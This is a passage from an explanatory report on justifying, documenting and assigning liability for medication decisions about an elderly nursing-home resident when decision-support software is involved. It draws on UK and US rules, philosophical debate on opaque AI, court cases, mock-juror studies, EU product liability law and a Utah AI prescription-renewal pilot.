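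Applied to the resident's zolpidem, with her age taken into account, a justified decision needs:

- an indication: why someone started the drug four years ago, and whether she still has that problem;
- her goals, such as sleeping through the night or walking to the dining room without fear;
- the benefit she can expect in the time she is likely to live;
- the harms of continuing and the harms of stopping;
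- the alternatives, including no change;
- her consent, or a lawful decision on her behalf if she can't make it herself;
- a plan for monitoring;
- a named person who answers for the decision.

Life expectancy is not on the council's list, but Chen and Tao include it among the things a pharmacist has to weigh for an older patient. It can change the answer even when nothing else differs. Take the earlier invented figures, in which stopping zolpidem lowers the risk of falling within a year from 50% to 40%. If the risk is steady, the chance of at least one fall in t years is

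1 − (1 − p)^t

where p is the yearly risk. Suppose the taper takes three months and protects her only once it is complete. With fifteen months to live, she has a full year to benefit, and her risk over that year drops by 10 percentage points. With six months to live, she has only three months (t = 0.25), and her risk over those months drops from about 16% to 12%. The bad nights during the taper are the same in both cases.

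Renewing an old prescription needs a justification too. The General Medical Council's core standards, quoted in its *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices*, hold repeat prescriptions to the same test of knowledge and need. A doctor who renews the zolpidem every month because nobody has complained doesn't meet that test. Under the standards, records should usually include the patient's concerns and preferences, decisions to take no action, when to review a decision, and who wrote the entry. The British Pharmacological Society's *Clinical Prescribing Principles* also include documenting prescribing decisions accurately.

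The General Medical Council's *Keeping up to date and ensuring safe prescribing* encourages doctors to use electronic systems that make prescribing safer, for example by highlighting interactions. It also suggests they consider writing the indication on the prescription. If the duloxetine prescription had stated that the drug was for nerve pain, the software would have had that information.

Physician associates can't prescribe, but they can propose a medicine for a doctor to review and sign, and the council holds them responsible for their part in the process. Decision support software also proposes medicines for someone else to sign. Its supplier may have duties, but nobody behind the software has examined the resident or can explain to her daughter why the medicine was right for her mother.

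### Consent and capacity

Doctors in the UK must presume that every adult can make decisions about her own care. If a doctor is unsure, she applies a legal test. In England and Wales, the test under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a decision. The test covers one decision at a time, so a resident who can no longer manage her money may still be able to decide about a sleeping pill. Spoken consent is enough for most prescribing.

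If the resident can't decide, the doctor may prescribe what is likely to be of overall benefit to her. The General Medical Council uses "overall benefit" to cover the legal standards of "benefit" in Scotland and "best interests" in the rest of the UK. In England and Wales, a best-interests decision must consider her past and present wishes and, where practicable, the views of those who care for her. A daughter may remember that her mother always dreaded losing her independence, or that her mother has slept badly since she was forty. In the United States, state law determines who may decide for the resident.

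An off-site prescriber cannot judge any of this well. The council suggests that a face-to-face consultation may be more appropriate when the doctor is unsure about the patient's capacity or needs to examine them. Both could apply to an 86-year-old who keeps falling.

Consent is also less straightforward when the proposal is to withdraw a drug. The resident can refuse any treatment, but refusing a taper amounts to asking for another month of zolpidem. If a British doctor still thinks, after discussing it with the patient, that a treatment won't serve the patient's needs, she should not provide it. She should explain why and mention the right to a second opinion. But stopping abruptly after four years of use would be dangerous, so in practice the doctor and resident have to agree on something the resident is willing to try.

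### The rule for US nursing homes

The regulation 42 CFR 483.45 turns part of this into a paper trail that inspectors can check. It applies to nursing homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, and it works like this:

1. A licensed pharmacist reviews every resident's medicines at least once a month, including the medical chart.
2. The pharmacist reports any irregularity in writing to the attending physician, the medical director and the director of nursing.
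3. The attending physician records that she has reviewed the irregularity and what action, if any, she has taken.
4. If she changes nothing, she records why.

An irregularity includes a drug taken for too long, or one whose harmful effects suggest a lower dose. Four years of zolpidem and two falls would qualify. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the physician "must" document her review and any action, but only "should" document her reason for making no change. The wording is the same in the 2025 inspection guidance.

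Inspectors, called surveyors, follow guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs both programmes. CMS revised much of this guidance in April 2025. Its *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025) tells surveyors that a physician who writes that she disagrees with the pharmacist must also give some clinical basis. The form surveyors take with them, *Unnecessary Medications, Chemical Restraints/Psychotropic Medications, and Medication Regimen Review Critical Element Pathway* (2025), directs them to ask the physician whether she changed the medicine or documented a reason for not changing it. CMS's *Revision History for LTC Survey Process Documents and Files* (2026), updated on August 13, 2026, shows that Appendix PP was updated again on July 31, 2025, but does not describe the changes. It lists no later revision of the appendix,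 although it records an updated list of citation codes in April 2026.

The duty to respond applies to the pharmacist's report, so a software alert about the resident's zolpidem triggers it only if the pharmacist reads the alert, agrees with it and reports it. She can't just sign a printout of the software's list, because surveyors can cite a home if her findings show no sign that she also read the chart. CMS allows her to do parts of the review off site, but warns that some information may come only from talking to staff and the resident, and that records such as pain charts may not be electronic.

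#### Limits on psychotropic medicines

The rules are stricter for psychotropic drugs, which the regulation defines as drugs that affect mental processes and behaviour. CMS's *Appendix PP State Operations Manual* (2025) applies these stricter rules to all antipsychotics, antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs and hypnotics, whatever they are prescribed for. The resident's duloxetine therefore counts as psychotropic although she takes it for pain. Software handles this sort of rule well because the rule depends only on the drug's class, but a physician who thinks of duloxetine as a painkiller could easily forget that the rule applies.

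Residents on these drugs must receive gradual dose reductions and non-drug measures, unless there is a clinical reason against them. In the first year, a home can comply by, for example, attempting a reduction in two separate quarters, with at least a month between attempts. The record should give the date and result of each attempt and the plan for future ones. If it contains neither an attempt nor a reason against one, the home is out of compliance. No attempt has been mentioned so far for either of the resident's drugs. If her chart contains nothing more, a surveyor could cite the home even if its software had never produced an alert.

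CMS gives two examples of acceptable reasons for not reducing a dose. In the first, continued use follows current standards of practice, and the physician explains why a reduction would probably impair the resident's function or worsen a disorder. This case would be hard to make for four years of zolpidem. In the second, symptoms returned or worsened after the latest attempt to reduce the dose in the home, and the physician explains why another attempt now would probably do harm. The physician also needs evidence that staff tried non-drug measures or that these were unsuitable.

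"As needed" orders for psychotropic drugs expire after 14 days. The prescriber can extend most of them by recording a reason and a duration, but for an antipsychotic she has to examine the resident in person and write a new order. This affects tapers. If a prescriber changes zolpidem from "every night" to "as needed", the order runs out in two weeks, while an order for fixed alternate nights doesn't.

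Before anyone starts or increases a psychotropic drug, the nursing home must tell the resident or her representative about the benefits, risks and alternatives, and she may decline. CMS does not spell out the same steps for reducing a drug, but she still has a general right to take part in decisions about her treatment.

The April 2025 revision also moved these requirements into the section on chemical restraints, which are drugs given to discipline residents or make them easier to look after. A drug that has this effect counts as a restraint even if nobody intended it. If zolpidem left the resident drowsy for long periods and the staff did nothing about it, the surveyor would have to class the violation as actual harm or worse.

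In the monthly review, a physician who accepts the pharmacist's advice only has to record what she did, while one who refuses also has to explain why. This rewards agreement, which is a problem if the pharmacist has copied the advice from software that is often wrong. CMS partly corrects this by telling homes to record the evaluation and reasoning behind a psychotropic treatment. But surveyors check the basis of a decision without practising medicine, so a poor decision with a well-written reason may pass.

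### Whether a reliable system needs to explain itself

Philosophers disagree about how much an explanation adds once a system has been shown to be accurate. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), argues that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody fully understands why lithium steadies mood. When knowledge of causes is this incomplete, choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain could harm patients. London wants developers to prove a system's accuracy for a defined task and users to use it only for that task.

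This argument is persuasive about mechanisms. A sensible prescriber would not withhold duloxetine from the resident just because its effect on nerve pain is only partly understood. But a doctor who gave aspirin in 1950 knew what it was for, how much to give and who should avoid it, and an unexplained instruction to taper zolpidem doesn't provide that kind of knowledge. Software can also change in ways that a drug like aspirin doesn't, as when alerts in Boston malfunctioned after a server restart.

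London's condition has not been met for this kind of advice either, because the large trials have not shown that medication reviews by software prevent falls. If a good trial found that residents fell half as often when prescribers followed an opaque system, London's argument would be much harder to reject, and a care home that refused the system for lack of an explanation would have to give its residents a very good reason.

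In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma distinguish believing a result from acting on it. On their account, which they call computational reliabilism, a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's output if the system is reliable. The evidence of reliability comes from technical checks and validation, tests of robustness, the record of earlier uses, and expert knowledge. They argue that before acting, the doctor needs a justified belief but must also deliberate about what would be desirable for the patient.

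This division works for a risk score, such as the resident's 26%, but the recommendation "Taper zolpidem" combines a belief with a course of action, so the prescriber has to separate the two before she can use it.

Reliability also depends on which patients a model was tested on, so one tested on outpatients may not be reliable for a frail woman in a nursing home. The expert panel in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* similarly ties trust to a specific task, and wants people to promote trust only when it is well grounded. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms* discusses a weaker, indirect trust, which rests on the people who develop and regulate a system. Most prescribers probably rely on this kind, since few will ever read a validation report. Doctors who trusted Practice Fusion in this way received opioid advice that a drug company had paid for.

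In *Computer knows best?* (2019), Rosalind McDougall argues that treatment recommendations contain value judgements, using IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments, as her example. If a system's values are fixed and hidden, she argues, medicine risks a return to paternalism, with a computer instead of a doctor determining what is best for the patient. She wants "value-flexible" systems that can respond to each patient's goals.

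A small calculation shows how a value judgement can hide in the zolpidem advice. Suppose the taper costs the resident N bad nights and lowers her chance of a fall by r. Let F be the number of bad nights she would accept to avoid one certain fall. Counting only sleep and falls, the taper is worthwhile for her if

r × F > N

If a taper lowers the chance of a fall by 10 percentage points and causes 30 bad nights, it is worthwhile only if F, the number of bad nights a resident would accept to avoid one fall, is above 300. A resident who is terrified of breaking her hip might put F at 1,000, while one who has fallen twice without injury and hates lying awake might put it at 100. Recommending a taper to both in effect assumes that F is above 300 for each of them. The rule trace can list every fact correctly without showing this assumption.

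In his reply to McDougall, *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019), Ezio Di Nucci argues, among other objections, that she fails to distinguish advice from decisions and that machine learning could make care more personal. The distinction is sound, and a doctor can still ask the resident what she wants. But in the intensive-care experiments, advice influenced doctors' doses even when they rejected it, so an assumption built into the advice can also affect the decision. Doctors have hidden preferences too, and a system that asked about the resident's goals and showed how they changed the ranking could improve on a hurried prescriber, an opportunity McDougall also sees.

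Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), assume that AI systems will outperform doctors. Doctors would then have some obligation to follow the systems' advice but could not explain it to patients. Bjerring and Busch argue that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together. *Ethics of AI in Radiology* cites a related test from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, which is whether someone could explain to an individual how the system reached its conclusion in her case.

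The resident needs to know what zolpidem does, what may happen if she stops taking it and what else she could try. Her doctor can explain all of this without mentioning an algorithm, so she arguably doesn't need to know how the software works.

The objection is much stronger when the system's output is the only reason for the advice. If an opaque model recommended stopping a drug that no guideline warns against, the doctor could tell the resident only how often the model had been right. Some patients would accept that, as they accept a surgeon's success rate, but it gives them little to discuss. Bjerring has since co-written the defence of post hoc explanations with Hatherley and Munch, so he evidently thinks even an imperfect explanation can be worth having.

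### Two entries for the resident's record

The two entries below have the same coded facts and software recommendation, but the other details and the decisions differ. Those other details are invented, and the doses are examples, not prescribing advice.

In this version, the prescriber accepts the taper:

| Record entry | Could the software supply it? |
|---|---|
| Two falls in three months. Zolpidem 5 mg nightly for four years. Beers Criteria advise against it after falls. | Yes, from the record and the coded rule. |
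| Night staff say both falls were around 3 a.m., on the way to the toilet. | Only if someone had entered the times. The prescriber phoned the home. |
| Started in hospital after her husband died. She no longer lies awake grieving. | A language model might find the first sentence in an old letter. The second came from the resident. |
| Seen today. She understands the choice, can weigh it and can decide for herself. | No. |
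| She fears another fall more than some bad nights and agrees to a taper. | No. |
| 2.5 mg nightly for six weeks, then 2.5 mg on fixed alternate nights for six weeks, then stop. | It could offer a standard schedule. The prescriber has to decide whether it suits her. |
| Staff to log sleep and falls, take her to the toilet at bedtime, and call me after any fall or three bad nights in a row. | It could suggest a template, but not confirm that the night staff can do this. |
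| Repeat creatinine on Friday and decide about duloxetine then. | It could prompt for the test. |
| Dr Jones, October 7. Review November 4. | It can add the name and date, but Dr Jones answers for the decision. |

In this version, she declines it:

| Record entry | Could the software supply it? |
|---|---|
| Pharmacist advises a zolpidem taper because of two falls and four years' use. | Yes. |
| Reviewed. No change to zolpidem for now. | No. This is the decision. |
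| Halved the dose in March for three weeks. She slept two hours a night and was too tired for physiotherapy. | The dose and dates, yes. The effects only if staff had recorded them. |
| Less daytime napping and no tea after 4 p.m. did not help. | Only if staff had recorded it. |
| Both falls were after lunch, on standing up. Her blood pressure today dropped from 138 to 102 when she stood. | No. Someone had to ask about the falls and take the readings. |
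| Duloxetine can cause this, and her kidney function is worse. Lower that dose first and watch her pain. | It could supply the side effect and the kidney result. The order of the changes is a judgement. |
| Another taper now would probably cost her the walking she has regained. | No. |
| She can decide for herself, knows zolpidem may add to her risk of falling, and wants to keep it for now. | No. |
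| Dr Jones, October 7. Review December 2, or at once after a night-time fall. | It can add the name and dates and send a reminder. |

If the resident could not make the decision, the sentences about her capacity and agreement would have to change in either entry. The prescriber would record what the resident could not understand or weigh, the people consulted and what they said about the resident's wishes, and why the choice was in the resident's best interests.

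The refusal should satisfy a US surveyor because it gives the date and result of an attempted reduction, the non-drug measures, the harm expected from another attempt and a date for reconsidering. A good geriatric pharmacist might still dispute it, which she could not do without the entry's description of what happened in March. Halving the dose in one step is abrupt, and withdrawal, rather than a continuing need for the drug, could have caused the three weeks of poor sleep. She might suggest smaller steps once the blood pressure is under control.

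Once the physician has recorded a valid reason for an irregularity, the pharmacist doesn't have to report it again every month unless something changes. Alert designers could copy this rule. The zolpidem alert could show Dr Jones's reason to the next prescriber and otherwise stay silent until December 2, a new fall or a worse creatinine result.

### Why pasting in the system's text is not a justification

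Suppose Dr Jones copies the full explanation from the screen into the record and signs it. The explanation may be entirely true, but the software would have produced the same text for both versions of the resident: the one who fell at 3 a.m. and wants to stop taking the pill, and the one who fell after lunch and can't sleep without it. So the text can't explain why a taper is right for one and wrong for the other.

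Pasting also puts unchecked output into the medical record. In the earlier example, the language model's draft included the claim that the resident fell at night, although the record gave no times. Once Dr Jones signs the note, the next doctor will reasonably assume that she asked the nurses. The next time the software runs, it may cite "fell at night" from her note as evidence, and by then people may have forgotten that the software generated the claim without evidence.

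When a prescriber rejects a recommendation by selecting "Benefits outweigh risks" from a menu, a surveyor learns little more than that the prescriber disagreed. A language model could write a much more convincing justification that mentions a failed taper and a worried daughter, but the surveyor could not tell from the wording whether any of it had happened. She would have to interview the prescriber, the staff and the resident, as CMS directs surveyors to do when they have concerns about psychotropic prescribing. A prescriber who had pasted the text would struggle to describe the events in it.

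Prescribers can reasonably use words they did not write. Doctors dictate notes, use templates and let software draft letters, and a sentence that Dr Jones has checked is hers whoever typed it. A useful system would fill in the facts and rules it can support, and leave marked blanks for the time of the falls, the resident's wishes and the reason for the decision. It should not fill those blanks with plausible text, because a busy prescriber will be tempted to leave it there.

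The home should keep the system's output, with its date and rule version, separately from the prescriber's own entry. If the resident breaks her hip in November, anyone asking who was at fault will need to know what the software displayed and what Dr Jones found out for herself.

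## Who is liable when a medication decision harms an older patient

Suppose Dr Jones leaves the zolpidem unchanged, and in November the resident falls and breaks her hip. The family could sue Dr Jones, the nursing home, the pharmacist or the company that supplied the software. A claim against the people and organisations that cared for her would normally be for negligence, while a claim against the software company could also be for supplying a defective product. Courts have decided few cases about software advice, so lawyers mostly argue by analogy, and the answers differ between countries and between US states.

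### What the family has to prove

According to Mello and Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), a US claimant alleging negligence must show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused the injury. A prescriber owes her patient a duty, so the dispute is usually about whether she fell below the standard and whether that caused the injury.

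Courts compare a prescriber's decision with what a reasonably competent prescriber in the same field would have done at the time, so a bad outcome doesn't prove negligence. In England, a doctor usually meets this standard if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion stands up to logical scrutiny. A family could use the Beers Criteria as evidence of good practice, but the criteria allow exceptions and don't bind a court.

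Causation can defeat a claim even when the prescriber was careless. In the earlier invented figures, 50% of residents who stay on zolpidem fall within a year, compared with 40% of those who stop. If the drug protects nobody from falling, the chance that it was responsible for a particular resident's fall is

(risk with the drug − risk without it) / risk with the drug = (50 − 40) / 50 = 20%

US and English courts generally require proof that the carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. If the only evidence is statistical, the drug would have to more than double the risk of that injury. Evidence about how the patient was injured can change this. If a resident fell, for example, a night nurse's note that it happened at 3 a.m. could matter more in court than anything the software displayed.

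### Four versions of the resident's case

The best-known analysis of the doctor's position comes from Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a doctor who harms a patient is at most risk if she rejected advice to give standard care, or followed advice to depart from it, as HealthExec summarises the paper. Under current law, standard care protects her:

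| If the patient comes to harm | Doctor followed the advice | Doctor rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matched standard care | Probably not liable | At risk |
| Advice departed from standard care | At risk | Probably not liable |

The table leaves out whether the advice was correct for the patient, because a court judges the doctor by what she should have done with what she knew. The resident's case shows how a court's judgment of the doctor can differ from a judgment of the advice.

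The software correctly suggests a taper over 12 weeks. Dr Jones discusses it with the resident, who agrees, and she follows the advice. In the fifth week the resident sleeps badly, gets up and falls. Dr Jones made a reasonable choice, so a claim about the taper would probably fail. But if the night staff had phoned twice about bad nights and she had not called back, the family could sue over how the resident was monitored.

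Suppose the advice is correct and Dr Jones rejects it. She closes the alert, renews the zolpidem and records nothing, and the resident falls at 3 a.m. This is Dr Jones's weakest position, because the alert warned of the harm that followed. If she had written the detailed refusal from the previous section, she would have a good defence, even though the override and injury were the same.

A fault makes the software recommend a taper of 12 days instead of 12 weeks. Dr Jones signs it, and the resident has severe withdrawal symptoms. Having followed the software's advice is a poor defence, because a competent prescriber should know that 12 days is too fast after four years on the drug.

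Liability is harder to judge when the error is less obvious. Suppose the software reports no kidney problem with duloxetine because it used a creatinine result from eight months ago. If the screen showed the date, a court could find that Dr Jones should have noticed the result was old. If the screen did not show the date, she has a better defence and the family has a better claim against the supplier. A good explanation therefore moves some of the responsibility to the prescriber, which is fair only if she has time to read it.

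Dr Jones sees that the recommended 12-day taper is wrong and dismisses the alert. She then renews the zolpidem for three months without considering a slower taper, and the resident falls. She was right to reject the advice, but she still has to justify the renewal.

According to MedTech Dive, Price and his co-authors are concerned that the legal protection for standard care may lead doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, and so lose the benefit where the software is better. They expect this to change if AI becomes part of the standard of care. In the care of older people, the protection is also weaker than the table suggests. If a resident had already failed a taper, following the Beers advice would only superficially be standard care, because a competent geriatrician would have asked about the earlier attempt.

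### How courts have treated software

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 US court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, inside and outside health care. Claims about medical software involved three types: software that manages care or resources, software that doctors consult when making decisions, and software built into devices.

According to Mello and Guha, the court in *Lowe v. Cerner* upheld a claim that a confusing interface in care-management software had led doctors to believe they had scheduled a medication when they hadn't. A nursing home could face a similar problem if its software recorded the first step of a taper but left the old nightly order active.

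*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023) is closer to the resident's case. A heart-screening program classed a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", his doctors accepted this, and he died weeks later. The court allowed the claim that the doctors should have questioned the output, or reached the right answer themselves, to go to trial. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer wasn't a health care provider under state law. Another reason, as HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* explains, was that the licence left final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses with the clinic, so the developer owed no duty on those issues.

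That licence weakened the family's claim even though the patient had not negotiated it. Other courts have allowed negligence claims against developers, so a supplier can't count on the same result everywhere. In a non-medical case, one court dismissed a design claim, reasoning that an algorithm isn't a product.

Claimants who sue a US developer also generally have to identify the specific defect and explain how it produced the error, which Mello and Guha consider a heavy burden when the model is opaque. A family's expert could fairly easily find the fault in a written rule that looks for an outdated drug code. If the developer used a language model instead, she might be able to show only that the advice was wrong, so choosing an opaque model tends to protect the developer from liability.

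Federal law blocks some state injury claims about devices that the FDA has already reviewed. A supplier whose software is exempt from FDA device regulation can't use that defence, but it can point out that the prescriber was able to review the basis for the advice, which is a condition of the exemption.

### What mock jurors decide

Juries decide many US malpractice trials, so researchers have tested how lay people judge doctors who use AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) reports an online experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care to a doctor, who accepted or rejected the advice.

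Participants considered both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had followed the software, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Accepting advice to give standard care helped the doctor, but giving standard care after rejecting nonstandard advice offered no similar protection. This differs from the legal prediction that standard care should be safe whatever the software advised. Tobia and colleagues conclude that potential jurors are surprisingly favourable to doctors who use AI.

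If real jurors think this way, Dr Jones has reason to worry about overriding even bad advice. If she rejected a 12-day taper for a sensible slower one and the patient then fell, jurors might judge her more harshly because she had disagreed with the computer. To protect herself, she should record what was wrong with the recommendation as well as why she chose the alternative.

Newer experiments concern radiology. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes one by Bernstein's team, in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the AI had missed it too, half of the participants sided with the patient. When the AI had found it, noticeably more did. Some participants also learned the system's false omission rate, which is

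cases the AI wrongly cleared / all cases the AI cleared

When jurors were told how often the software missed bleeds, the share siding with the patient fell from half to one third in the version where both the radiologist and the software had missed the bleed. Jurors apparently found the radiologist's mistake more forgivable with this information.

Nobody seems to have run this test with medication alerts, where the more relevant figure would be how often an alert is unnecessary. In the Seoul emergency department, reviewers judged 354 of 382 alerts irrelevant. A doctor on trial for overriding one of the other 28 would want the jury to know that, because otherwise they would see from the log only that she overrode a warning.

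AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a March 2026 study by Michael Bruno of Penn State and colleagues at Brown University and Seton Hall. They tested whether a radiologist's order of work affects how mock jurors decide a malpractice case. In the case, the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleed worse. Jurors sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice, once without the AI and once with it. A prescriber could do something similar by writing down her plan before she opens the recommendation.

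These results are weak predictors of a verdict. Participants read a short case on their own, while real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Most claims settle before trial, and many US nursing homes ask residents to sign arbitration agreements, which keep disputes away from juries. In the UK and most of the EU, judges decide such cases. A missed bleed is also a clear mistake, whereas experts could disagree about whether an 86-year-old should have stayed on her sleeping pill.

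The experiments are more useful as evidence about doctors' incentives. If doctors believe that jurors will penalise them for disagreeing with software, they have a reason to follow it even against their own judgement. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) argues that legal protection for doctors who use AI would also encourage them to rely on it.

### The nursing home, the pharmacist and the contract

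A nursing home is usually liable for the negligence of its employees. If an off-site prescriber is an independent contractor, the family would have to sue the prescriber separately or show that the home itself was careless. A home could be careless with software by buying a rule set written for hospital wards, switching off kidney alerts because they annoy people, leaving a faxed creatinine result in a tray, or continuing to use the outdated 2019 Beers rules. Mello and Guha cite a case in which a hospital allegedly failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software handled administrative functions, the patients could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice.

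The pharmacist has her own professional duties, which in US nursing homes include the monthly review. If she read the alert about zolpidem, agreed with it and never reported it, the family could argue that she should have. If she reported it and Dr Jones dismissed it without a reason, her written report would support her defence and weaken Dr Jones's.

Several parties can be at fault for one injury. In the 12-day example, the developer released the update containing the error, the home may have installed it without testing it, the pharmacist may have missed the error, and Dr Jones signed the order. Courts' rules for dividing the damages vary by jurisdiction.

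A contract can settle part of the question in advance. Mello and Guha recommend indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. They suggest developers should pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse. They also want contracts to require insurance and information about validation and monitoring. In their view, health care organisations can get such terms because many AI companies compete for their business. A small nursing home is more likely to receive the supplier's standard terms, which can leave every clinical decision to the user and limit what the supplier will pay.

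Mello and Guha advise organisations to judge each tool by how likely it is to err, how likely someone is to catch the error, how much harm it could do, and how likely an injury is to lead to compensation. The likelihood of compensation is a poor guide to safety in a nursing home. An 86-year-old has no lost earnings to claim for, so a lawyer may decline a case that would be worth bringing for a patient of 40. A home that set its spending by legal risk would therefore spend too little on the safety of its residents' medicines.

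### The EU's new product liability rules

Under EU product liability law, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. Lawyers long disputed whether the 1985 directive covered software. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, settles this by defining software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026.

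The resident's existing system would stay under the old rules unless a later update changed it substantially enough to count as new. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also treats software, but not information, as a product, so it can cover a program that applies the Beers Criteria but not a PDF of them.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, and whether the product can keep learning after sale. If the product's purpose is to prevent harm, the court must also consider any failure to do so. This last factor could help a patient whose alert never appeared, as happened with the amiodarone rule in Boston.

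The directive also makes defects easier to prove:

- **Disclosure.** If the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. The court can require the company to present the material in an accessible and understandable form.
- **Presumed defect.** The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
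- **Presumed cause.** Once the family has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
- **Complex cases.** If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the family shows that what it alleges is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but the rules still make opacity a disadvantage for developers, whereas in the United States it helps them. A supplier that can't explain why its model recommended a 12-day taper is more likely to face a presumption, while a clear rule trace would give it evidence for a rebuttal. The directive may not help a family whose only evidence is the 20% figure, though, because the family must still meet the "likely" standard.

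Dr Jones's own mistake would not reduce what the supplier owes the resident, although the supplier could seek a contribution from her under national law. The supplier also could not rely on a contract that excluded its liability to the injured person, so a licence like HeartWise's would protect it much less. The directive would not normally apply to the nursing home, because the home didn't make the product. However, the home could take on a manufacturer's liability if it rewrote the rules enough to count as a substantial modification.

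Directives don't apply directly between a resident and a private company, so each member state has to write this one into national law by December 9, 2026. A family in a country that misses the deadline could have trouble relying on the new rules. Even after every country has adopted them, national laws will differ in some ways. For example, countries may hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

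Claims against Dr Jones or the home would still depend on national negligence law. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that the defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. European patients will therefore be able to use modern evidence rules only in claims against the supplier, because their country's older rules will still govern claims against the people who used the software.

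### The record needed to reconstruct the decision

Any of these claims depends on finding out what happened on the day. The final order, "zolpidem 5 mg nightly", reveals almost nothing about it. A usable record would contain the following:

| What to keep | In the resident's case | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input values, with their dates and sources | Creatinine 1.24 from this week, weight 52 kg with no date | Whether the system used current facts |
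| Version of the rule or model, and local settings | 2023 Beers rules, kidney alerts switched on | Whether the fault lay with the supplier or the home |
| The exact text on the screen, and anything behind a link | "Consider tapering" and the reasons below it | What Dr Jones could have known |
| Her response, with the time | Alert overridden, zolpidem renewed | Who decided, and when |
| Her reason | Failed taper in March, resident wants to continue | Whether the decision was justified |
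| Rules that the system checked but did not fire | Dementia rule: no diagnosis recorded | Why a warning never appeared |

An expert can reproduce a rule engine's alert by loading the old inputs and software version. A language model may produce different text the second time, so the home has to keep the original output, the prompt and any guideline passages the software retrieved. It has to keep these records long enough to cover later claims, which the EU directive generally allows for up to ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

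The record can protect Dr Jones. If it shows that the software used an old creatinine value without giving its date, she can demonstrate that the mistake was hard to see. If it shows that she opened the explanation, phoned the home and wrote down her reason before the fall, the family's lawyer will struggle to make her look careless. A reason added the day after the fall will look like an excuse, even if it is true.

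The log can also expose the prescriber, since time stamps might show that she dismissed thirty alerts in two minutes or never opened the link with the kidney result. Some of the Edmonton doctors feared this use of their override records. The fear is reasonable, but switching off the log wouldn't remove the risk, because the prescription would still exist and she would have no evidence that she had considered it. Lawyers should also see how many irrelevant alerts she received that day, because a log with only the alert she got wrong would be misleading.

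The supplier and the home both have reason to prefer a less detailed record, since a full one could show that they knew about a fault. In Boston, the logs did not show who had edited the lead-test rule. A home's contract with the supplier should therefore state who stores the record and how quickly the supplier must produce it after an injury.

### Renewals without a prescriber's review

In Utah, the state has agreed to let software renew some prescriptions, with the eventual aim of removing the doctor from most individual decisions. The company is Doctronic, whose chatbot asks patients about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, runs for 12 months with one possible extension of up to a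 year. It sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review a sample of 5–10% each month.

Doctronic's co-founder described the opening phase differently, as 250 renewals for each category of medicine, according to Fortune (2026). Either way, the pilot has not yet reached the stage that made headlines. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The state declined to suspend it, and the Utah Department of Commerce stressed in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was still the case in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges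 intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

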